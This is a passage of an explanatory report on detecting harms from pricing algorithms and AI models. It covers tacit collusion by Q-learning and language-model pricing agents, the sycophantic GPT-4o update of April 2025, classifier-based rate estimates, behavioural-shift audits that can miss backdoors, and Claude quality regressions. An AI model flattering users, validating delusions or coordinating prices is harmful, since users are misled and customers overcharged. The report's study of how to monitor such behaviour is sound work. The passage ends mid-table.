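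For the journal version, Clark and Ershov give an average increase of roughly 15% for adopters, and almost 40% in two- and three-station markets where all stations adopted. For these markets, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a summary of Ershov's later webinar, gives 30%, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) still uses 28%, from a 2020 draft. About a third is a reasonable summary, but the uncertainty is much larger than the differences between these figures. The January 2021 estimate of 38% had a confidence interval from about 10% to 66%.

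In the January 2021 draft, margins were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months after both stations adopted the software, 1.2 cents higher in the next six, and 3.9 cents higher after a year. Only the last increase is significant at the 5% level. The researchers interpret the delay before this increase as a sign that the programs were learning not to compete. If the programs had been bad at competing, margins should have been high from the start and then perhaps fallen. The figures also fit a gradual rise too small to detect in the first year.

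### The instrument and its weaknesses

Stations choose whether to adopt the software, and a well-managed station might be more likely both to adopt it and to earn a high margin. To isolate the software's effect on margins, the researchers used an instrumental variable, something that affects adoption but has no other influence on the station's margin. Their instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted the software. A brand's headquarters can train staff and subsidise equipment, and it has little reason to base these decisions on conditions at one station.

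In its simplest form, the estimate is a ratio:

effect of adoption = (change in margin when the instrument rises) / (change in adoption when the instrument rises).

In the January 2021 draft, a 10-percentage-point increase in the brand's share raised a station's chance of adopting by 6.5 points. If the average margin rose by 0.052 cents at the same time, the effect of adoption would be 0.052/0.065 = 0.8 cents, which is the draft's estimate for all stations. The full calculation also accounts for local population, weather and the number of competitors.

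The result depends heavily on this instrument, because a plain comparison of adopters with non-adopters found almost no effect. The instrument would mislead if brands changed something else in 2017. For example, if a headquarters told its stations to adjust prices more often and aim for higher margins, that would produce breaks in the markers, a high apparent adoption share and higher margins without any software. The researchers repeated the analysis with local broadband quality as the instrument and got similar, somewhat larger effects, which makes this explanation less likely. But their broadband data were too coarse to distinguish two stations in one postcode, so this check does not cover the most important result, the one for two-station markets.

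Errors in identifying adopters could also inflate the estimates. Assad and colleagues argue that missing some adopters would bias the effect towards zero, which is true of a plain comparison, but an estimate that uses an instrument can be biased upwards. If a brand's support leads ten stations to adopt and the break test finds only five of them, the calculation divides the total margin gain of all ten by five, which doubles the estimated effect.

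### How independent programs can reach high prices

Two stations can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the other to respond to a price cut. Suppose each earns €100 a day when both charge the low price and €150 when both charge the high price. A station that undercuts its rival earns €200 a day until the rival responds. If the rival takes a day to respond and then keeps its price low for two days, the undercutter gains €50 on the first day and loses €50 on each of the next two. If the rival responds within minutes, the undercutter gains almost nothing from the cut.

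The pricing data partly fit this explanation. In two-station markets where both stations had adopted the software, the chance that a station followed its rival's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, with no comparable change for price increases. The draft also estimates that undercutting fell by 13 percentage points, but undercutting happened on only about 10% of days in markets with no adopters. It cannot fall by more than its starting level, so the size of that estimate is unreliable.

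Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs could learn this behaviour in simulations. They used Q-learning, in which each program keeps a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*). Each value estimates the long-run profit from charging price *a* when the last prices were *s*. After each round the program updates the entry it used:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[π + δ max over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

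Here π is the profit just earned, *s*′ is the new set of prices, α controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is the weight given to future profit. The program usually charges the price with the highest value but sometimes tries a random one, less often as time passes. The programs could communicate only through prices. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), they learned to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own, then slowly returned to higher prices.

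One objection is that this learning is very slow. In the simulations, profits hardly changed for more than 500,000 rounds. A petrol station making nine price changes a day, the typical number after a break in that marker, would take about 150 years to make that many changes, though its software may reconsider prices far more often than it changes them. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) discusses this mismatch and uses a more modern learning method to address it.

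The result also depends on how the programs experiment with prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work by Abada and colleagues in which Q-learning programs that tried enough random prices did not collude. In *Learning to Charge More* (2025), prices stay fixed at a high level once the programs stop experimenting, because they never learned how profitable undercutting would be.

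The replication *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) casts doubt on the idea that the threat of retaliation kept the simulated prices high. It reproduced the high prices and confirmed that a one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But it then calculated the best way to deviate from the high price against each trained partner, and this raised profits by 17.5% on average. When the researchers paired programs from separate training runs, without further learning, coordination fell by 80%. The programs had adapted to their particular partners rather than learning a general strategy for keeping prices high.

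Customers pay the higher price whether the programs punish price cuts or have just not learned to undercut. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) shows that prices can rise even in a competitive equilibrium if firms use simple rules that react to rivals' prices. Monitoring only for retaliation could therefore miss some of the harm, whereas measuring margins would cover all three explanations.

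### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need long training in a particular market, which removes one practical barrier. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that Anthropic has already let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop. The paper's theoretical model suggests that coordination is harder to sustain when sellers differ in patience, because the less patient seller has more to gain from undercutting now. The paper tests this with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Experiments with identical sellers may therefore overstate the risk in real markets.

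Lee and Park (2026) conclude in *Faithful yet Collusive* that reading language models' written reasoning is not enough to detect collusion. They tested nine models in simulated markets with two or three sellers. The most collusive model accurately reported its intent to cooperate, so a reader could have caught it. But the model whose stated reasoning best matched the structure of its actual decisions still kept prices above the competitive level in both kinds of market. Even an accurate account of how one seller chose its price may contain nothing suspicious.

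### Monitoring the market

A petrol station that checked its own software would have seen higher profits, which is what it had paid for. A vendor would have seen satisfied customers, and if two neighbouring stations used different vendors, neither vendor would have had both stations' data. Monitoring for harm means comparing the margin across the whole market with margins in similar markets where fewer stations use software. Calculating the market-wide margin requires every station's prices, which were available in Germany because of the reporting rule. The rule may also have contributed to the problem, because it lets pricing software detect a rival's price cut almost at once.

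For stations that adopted the pricing software in mid-2017, the clearest rise in margins began around mid-2018. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) were circulating results by July 2020, so the rise took about two years to detect. The data end in December 2018, and it is unknown how long the higher margins lasted.

Faster detection would be difficult because costs, demand and regulation also affect margins. In April 2026 Germany limited stations to one price increase a day, at noon, with fines of up to €100,000 (Rengier and Preetz, *Tackling High Fuel Prices*, 2026). DICE, a competition economics institute in Düsseldorf, reports that petrol margins then rose by about six cents per litre on average, nearly twice the estimated effect of the software in two-station markets. The researchers could not reliably measure the effect on diesel margins because the observation period was too short. Diesel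 margins fluctuated widely during that period, and diesel prices had already risen sharply during the Iran conflict, before the rule took effect. An alarm based on margins alone could not have distinguished the effects of the software, the new rule and the conflict.

Comparing markets in the same month removes shocks that affect all of them equally, but local changes still cause false alarms. The estimated increase of 3.2 cents is about one standard deviation of monthly station margins. A cumulative sum chart on monthly figures would take about ten months to detect it, and charts for all 1,307 two-station markets would together give nearly three false alarms a month, even if margins otherwise varied only at random. The comparison also stops working once nearly every market has adopted the software.

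Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities carry out a census of pricing software at petrol stations. This seems the most useful first step, because researchers now have to infer which stations use the software, and that inference is one of the weakest parts of the evidence. They also suggest testing algorithms in simulated markets before use. However, coordination fell by 80% when programs were paired with partners they had not learned alongside, which suggests that a program could easily pass such a test and still keep prices high with its original partner.

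Even if an authority found the pattern, it might have no case. Clark and Ershov note that most competition laws focus on communication between firms, so a station that independently adopts pricing software would not usually break them. Recent cases mostly concern a shared tool. The US Department of Justice and several states are suing RealPage, whose software recommends rents, for allegedly helping landlords coordinate. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026, and that an official urged companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go. Turkey's competition authority cleared Amazon's Turkish business in an investigation into automatic pricing, according to Gide's *The Turkish Competition Board Clears Amazon Turkey* (2026). Competition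 authorities from the G7 countries had detection strategies on their agenda when they met in 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic pricing* (2025).

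## Behaviour rates and the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

A chatbot's users may like the behaviour that harms them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

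OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It spent the next two days watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Detection took about three days, far less than in the hospital or welfare cases, but the update reached many more people.

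Before launch, the model generally did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers who had talked with the model said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

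Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found the model too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In both accounts, people who read the output noticed something that the company's metrics had missed.

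The problem may also have started before April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, describes puzzling emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Although the emails praised ChatGPT, they were some of the first signs of harm.

### Improvements that combined badly

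To update a model, OpenAI has it write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Teams test many small changes separately and then combine them. The April update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data, and one of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

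A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the candid reply leads by

0.2(1 − *w*) − 0.4*w* = 0.2 − 0.6*w*,

which is positive as long as *w* is below one third. Two teams each propose a change that adds 0.2 to the weight of approval. Each change passes its own test, because the candid reply still wins by 0.08. With both changes the weight is 0.4, and the flattering reply wins by 0.04.

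Testing the combined model can reveal such a reversal only if a test measures the behaviour that changed. OpenAI tested the combined model but had no launch evaluation for sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

### Why user approval hid the harm

According to the New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times, four employees said users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. A control chart of either measure would have shown an improvement.

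*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a later study of Anthropic's model Claude, suggests that this was not an isolated case. It looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that did not reflect their own values. In one severe pattern, Claude affirmed over dozens of exchanges a user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

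Ratings fell well below average in conversations with signs that the user had acted on Claude's words and regretted it. They stayed above average when the user had adopted a false belief, presumably because the user still held it. Ratings can therefore reveal harm that people recognise, but a short A/B test may end before they recognise it.

AI companies often train a preference model to predict which responses people will favour, and use its scores as a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen responses were disempowering about as often as the responses in general, so this preference model did not correct the problem, though it also did not amplify it as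 raw ratings might have done.

### Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

To find out how often its model flatters people, a company has to measure the flattery directly. It takes a random sample of live conversations and has a classifier, usually another language model with written instructions, label each one. People then label some of the same conversations by hand, which gives the classifier's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) and specificity (the share of other conversations it correctly leaves unflagged). The company uses these figures to correct the observed rate for missed cases and false alarms.

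The sample should be random because the conversations that users choose to rate are unusual. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated interactions and found that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but they could not tell why. Better models may make fewer simple mistakes, so that fewer people leave ratings about those mistakes and other problems make up a larger share of the ratings.

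If the true rate is θ, the classifier correctly flags a share θ × sensitivity of all conversations and wrongly flags a share (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity). The observed rate is the sum of the two, and solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

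Suppose 0.15% of conversations contain some harmful behaviour, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It correctly flags 0.135% of all conversations and wrongly flags about 0.1%, so the observed rate is about 0.235%, and over 40% of the flags are wrong. Correcting for sensitivity and specificity recovers the true rate: (0.00235 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0015. If the true rate and sensitivity stayed the same, a small change in specificity would still change the observed rate substantially.

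| Specificity | Observed rate | Share of flagged conversations that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.13% | 88% |
| 99.9% | 0.23% | 43% |
| 99.99% | 0.14% | 7% |

The correction works only if the operator knows the specificity very precisely. If the operator believes it is 99.9% but it is 99.8%, the corrected rate is 0.26% instead of 0.15%. Sampling more conversations does not fix this. With a million conversations, the margin of error from sampling is only about 0.01 percentage points, but the wrong specificity still adds 0.11.

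### How many conversations people have to label

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty that remains after correction:

variance ≈ [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

Here *p* is the observed rate in *n* conversations, *q*₀ is the specificity estimated from *m*₀ hand-labelled harmless conversations, and *q*₁ is the sensitivity estimated from *m*₁ harmful ones. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 hand labels are enough for a confidence interval ten percentage points wide. An interval that wide may be good enough for a common behaviour.

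The estimate is too imprecise to be useful when the behaviour is rare. In the 0.15% example, with 1,000 hand labels of each kind, uncertainty about specificity contributes nearly 5,000 times as much variance as uncertainty about sensitivity. The margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. Reducing it to 0.02 points would take about 120,000 hand-labelled harmless conversations.

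Checking a random sample of the conversations that the classifier flagged takes much less work. If reviewers read 500 of them and confirm 57.5%, the rate of correctly flagged conversations is 0.235% × 0.575 = 0.135%. Dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives 0.15%, with a margin of error of about 0.01 percentage points from the review. The sensitivity is then the weak point, because measuring it requires harmful conversations that the classifier missed, and these are scattered among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. If the operator uses known cases instead, they may be unusually obvious, which would make the classifier look more sensitive than it is.

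A classifier that misses most cases can make a service look safe. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 study of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, describes an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns and reported no failures at all on one set of conversations. The study concludes that a reported rate near zero from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate. The correction formula does not solve this problem, because an observed rate of zero gives a corrected rate of zero or less.

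The errors can also change when the model does. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set of hand labels for several models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. A new version may flatter people more subtly, so that the classifier misses more of the flattery and the observed rate falls without any real improvement.

This is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports that in early live tests of GPT-5's main chat model, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Another passage, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, says that OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. If the live measurement relied on a similar scorer, the model may partly have learned to avoid what the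 scorer could recognise. Having people label a fresh sample of the new model's responses would help settle this. Still, a fall of 69% is large enough that much of it is probably real.

### Published rates for ChatGPT and Claude

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many users showed signs of a mental health crisis. In December, Sharma and colleagues sampled 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports newer, direct measurements of sycophancy from March and April 2026.

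| Service and date | What the classifier looked for | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users |
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users |
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users |
| Claude, December 2025 | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% of conversations |
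| Claude, December 2025 | Severe user vulnerability | About 0.3% of conversations |
| Claude, March–April 2026 | Sycophancy when giving personal guidance | 9% of guidance conversations |

The ChatGPT rates describe the users' state, not the model's behaviour. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users by then, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week, but most of them may have got a good response. OpenAI estimates that responses falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common, but does not say how common they had been. It warns that its estimates may change materially, and that a useful classifier for such rare events has to tolerate some false positives. It does not publish the classifier's sensitivity or specificity, so nobody outside the company can correct the rates for the classifier's errors.

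Counting users instead of conversations also raises the false alarm rate. If each user has ten conversations a week and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations, it will wrongly flag about 1% of harmless users each week, several times the reported rates. If OpenAI's figures are roughly right, its system must therefore have a much lower false alarm rate per conversation or include further checks.

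In the December study, a small model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Sharma and colleagues checked both steps against human labels. The small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so the published rates may be about a tenth too low. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating.

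That second check is too lenient to confirm the severe rate, because a "moderate" conversation that the model rated "severe" would count as agreement. About 1,140 conversations in the sample were rated severe for reality distortion, and roughly 6,000 appear to have been rated moderate. If the model had wrongly rated a tenth of the moderate conversations as severe, they would make up over half of the severe total. The researchers say that their results are not high-precision estimates, and the data support little more than the claim that the severe rate is around one in a thousand or fewer.

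The 2026 figures are more reliable because the behaviour is more common. Anthropic found about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their personal lives, and an automatic grader judged whether Claude was willing to push back, hold its position and speak frankly. It found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user had pushed back and 9% of those where the user had not.

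Anthropic does not report the grader's error rates. If its sensitivity were 90% and its specificity 95%, the true overall rate would be about 5% instead of 9%, and the rate for relationships would be about 24%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the rate for relationship advice would still be well above the overall rate, provided the grader's errors are similar across topics.

Measuring sycophancy in this way could probably have stopped the April update. If the old version of GPT-4o had flattered users in 9% of guidance conversations and the new one in 18%, a sample of about 220 such conversations from each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People could have labelled that many by hand during the A/B test. The 9% is Claude's rate and the doubling is a guess, since OpenAI has not published the rates for either version. Detecting rare harms takes far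 more data. To detect a rise from 0.15% to 0.30% with the classifier in the worked example would take about 26,000 conversations from each version, which a service of ChatGPT's size could still collect easily.

### Definitions, outcomes and privacy

A rate depends on what counts as a case. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied two definitions to the same ChatGPT conversations. According to epocrates' summary for clinicians, *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), the rate across 620,699 conversations was 0.21% when a case required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90%, or 23 times as high, when any mental health content counted.

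The classifier's reported accuracy is hard to reconcile with either rate. On 370 hand-coded conversations, its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 95%. At that specificity, false alarms alone would produce an observed rate of about 5%, and correcting either rate for classifier error gives a negative number. The classifier must have raised false alarms less often on the full collection, possibly because the hand-coded sample contained more borderline cases. Specificity measured on a small, selected sample can differ greatly from specificity on ordinary traffic.

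Experts also disagree about individual cases. According to OpenAI, clinicians judging whether ChatGPT's responses to people in distress were desirable agreed 71% to 77% of the time. A classifier cannot match all of their judgments when they disagree, so a company should publish its definition and examples along with the rate. Anthropic's researchers published their classification prompts for the disempowerment study, and other companies could apply them to their own models.

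Even a perfectly labelled conversation seldom shows what happened afterwards. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted a false belief, often acting on it, in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had taken an action they regretted in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably lower bounds, because someone who sends a message drafted by Claude and regrets it may never return to say so. Anthropic also says that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and proposes interviewing people after they have received guidance. Interviews would be closer to an audit of outcomes, although people who agree to them may differ from those who don't.

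Privacy limits how well anyone can check the labels. In both Anthropic studies, language models read the conversations and gave the researchers only totals and summaries. For the guidance study, staff checked a small number of labels by hand, using conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. Rated conversations are unusual, so the grader's accuracy on them may not hold for the rest. The disempowerment study looked at each conversation separately, so it could not follow a person who became more dependent on Claude over several months. Outside researchers have even less access. McBain and colleagues had to use conversations that people had chosen to make public, and people in a crisis seem less likely to share theirs.

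### Testing whether a model's behaviour has shifted

A company or regulator can look for a change in a model without reading any user's conversations. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that sends the same prompts to the old and new versions, scores every response from 0 to 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity, and tests whether the two sets of scores differ. The test is anytime-valid and works by betting, like the monitors for hospital risk models.

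A small neural network, φ, places the bets. It learns from earlier prompts which scores are typical of the old version and which of the new. If the next prompt produces a score of *b* from the old version and *b*′ from the new one, the payoff multiplies the auditor's imaginary wealth by

(1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) / e^ε,

where ε is the size of change that the auditor is prepared to ignore. If the bets earn 1% per prompt on average and ε is zero, the wealth takes about 300 prompts to reach 20, the same alarm level as in the hospital example. Richter and colleagues used an ε of 0.0038 to allow for the variation caused by different text-generation settings. With the same bets, that tolerance would raise the number to about 490.

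The main experiment used ten altered versions each of three small open models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, made by removing their safety training. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs, and it detected larger changes with fewer prompts. When the test compared the translation quality of Llama 3 and a model built for many languages, 100 prompts were enough to detect the difference in nearly every run. An auditor should therefore expect to need about 100 prompts for an obvious change and 2,000 or more for a subtle one.

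When both sets of responses came from the same model, the betting test raised a false alarm in one of 24 runs for Llama 3 and in none for the other two models. Repeating an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after each batch gave two false alarms in 24 runs for two of the models and none for the third. These numbers are too small to show that either method is better, and the case for the betting test depends on its mathematical guarantee.

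The experiments also show why it is worth testing a model that looks unchanged. Richter and colleagues trained five versions of Llama 3 on groups of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, translation and describing code, and average toxicity rose. One of the five became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. Training for one purpose had changed another behaviour, much as it did in the April update.

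To catch that update, the test would have needed a sycophancy score, which OpenAI had not included in its launch process. It would also have needed a sensible tolerance, because OpenAI meant to change ChatGPT's personality. With no tolerance, the test could have raised an alarm over the intended change, and staff might have dismissed the alarm. A company would do better to choose in advance several behaviours that an update shouldn't change, and test each with prompts designed to elicit misbehaviour. With ordinary prompts, 500 responses would contain on average less than one example of a behaviour that occurs 0.15% of the time. The test can also miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, because the scores stay the same unless a prompt happens to contain that trigger.

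## The drops in Claude's quality in 2025 and 2026

Users liked the flattering version of ChatGPT, so their reactions hid the harm, but they complained when Claude got worse at its work. In two episodes, they complained before Anthropic's own tests found anything wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains a decline in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains another in March and April 2026, which affected the programming tool Claude Code and two related products. Each decline had three overlapping causes.

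| Change | Type | Start | Fix | Days | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Fault | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | Investigation after user reports |
| Corrupted output | Fault | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Investigation after user reports |
| Compiler bug in choosing words | Fault | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | About 10 and 18 | Investigation after user reports |
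| Lower reasoning effort | Intended | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | User feedback |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | Fault | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | User reports |
| Limit on reply length | Intended | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Broader tests during the investigation |

The drop in quality wasted people's time, some cancelled their subscriptions, and security professionals warned of dangerously poor code, according to Fortune (2026). This harm is much less serious than a false accusation of fraud. But a model's refusals and safety warnings depend on the same servers, settings and prompts, so a similar fault could weaken them, and users would have less reason to complain. If a fault lowered the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses from 99% to 98%, the number of harmful answers would double, but people who got the help they wanted would be unlikely to report it. A company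 would need about 2,300 test prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

### Three faults in the servers

In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing servers for requests of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). On 5 August it began mistakenly sending some shorter requests for its Sonnet 4 model to these servers. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

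About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server ("sticky" routing), some users got a series of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The fix did not reach every cloud platform that offers Claude until 18 September, 44 days after the fault began.

The second fault was a wrong setting on Google's TPU chips, one of three kinds of hardware that run Claude. It occasionally caused Claude to assign a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the replies, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

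The compiler bug was harder to diagnose. To write each token, Claude calculates the probability of every candidate, discards the least likely ones and picks at random from the rest. Parts of this calculation used different numerical precision, so the chips sometimes produced conflicting results about which token was most likely and dropped it. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025, its engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, unaware that it had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates their code for the chips. That bug sometimes made a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens return completely wrong results. If three candidates had probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3% and the method lost the first, Claude would choose the second 70% of the time.

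The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, and it could behave differently when engineers turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The reasoning effort setting controls how long Claude thinks before it answers. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the program look frozen. In its tests, medium effort had made Claude slightly less intelligent but had greatly reduced waiting, and a notice in the program explained the change. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the new default, so the company restored the old one in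 April.

The second change affected Claude's earlier reasoning, which normally stays in the conversation so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour's break, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of that record, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

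Finally, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that told Claude to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep most final replies to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that the prompt had caused a 3% drop for two models.

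The effort default and the length limit worked as Anthropic intended, which affects how a company can detect the harm. Faults often break a rule that a program can check. For instance, the most likely token should always remain a candidate, so a single violation proves there is a bug, and a check for this would almost never raise a false alarm. Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check single parts of a program. His criticism seems fair for the compiler bug, although a test would have needed to cover the conditions that triggered it.

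An intended change breaks no such rule, so someone has to measure how much it lowers quality and decide whether the loss is acceptable. With the effort default, Anthropic had measured a small loss but misjudged how much users would mind. With the length limit, its first tests did not detect the loss.

### Why the tests missed the declines

Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model, and deploys it to a small group. In 2025 these checks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Suppose a programming task takes 20 steps, a fault corrupts 1% of steps, and Claude corrects nine out of ten of the resulting errors. Users would see errors, such as strange characters, in about 18% of tasks, but only about 2% of tasks would fail because of one. On a test that records only success or failure, a pass rate of 80%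 would fall to 78.4%.

The deletion bug in 2026 got past human and automatic code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program, and staff who used the product. It affected only sessions idle for over an hour, and an automatic test that runs a task from start to finish would rarely pause that long. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Many staff also used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

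A control chart might have detected this bug sooner. Claude Code saves money by reusing stored computation from earlier in a session, and each deletion made some of that stored work useless. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. A chart of reuse after long breaks would have shown an unusual fall without anyone having to judge Claude's answers.

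In both episodes the causes overlapped and affected different users at different times, so the reports did not point to a single fault. In 2025 Anthropic also failed at first to connect a surge in complaints on 29 August with the routine server change made that day. Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. A company that keeps such rules to protect its users needs tests that can find faults without access to private conversations.

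### The sample size for a small drop

Anthropic admits that in 2025 it relied too much on noisy evaluations. The noise is considerable even in a large test. If the old version passes a share *p*₁ of test items and the new one a share *p*₂, the number of independent items needed for each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm per comparison, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 80% to 77%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.337 / 0.0009, or about 2,900 items per version. If Anthropic's "3% drop" was relative, the score would fall only to 77.6%, and detecting the change would take about 4,500 items per version.

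Giving both versions the same items can reduce this number, because some items are easy for both and others are too hard for both. An item on which the versions agree provides no evidence of a difference, so McNemar's test counts only the items that one version passes and the other fails. If nothing has changed, each of these is equally likely to favour either version. Suppose 870 items include 57 that only the old version passes and 30 that only the new version passes. If nothing had changed, a split at least this uneven would occur only about one time in 200.

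If the versions disagree on a share *D* of items and the pass rate falls by *d*, the number of items needed is

*n* = [1.96√*D* + 0.84√(*D* − *d*²)]² / *d*².

| Items on which the versions disagree | Passed only by the old version | Passed only by the new version | Items needed to detect a 3-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
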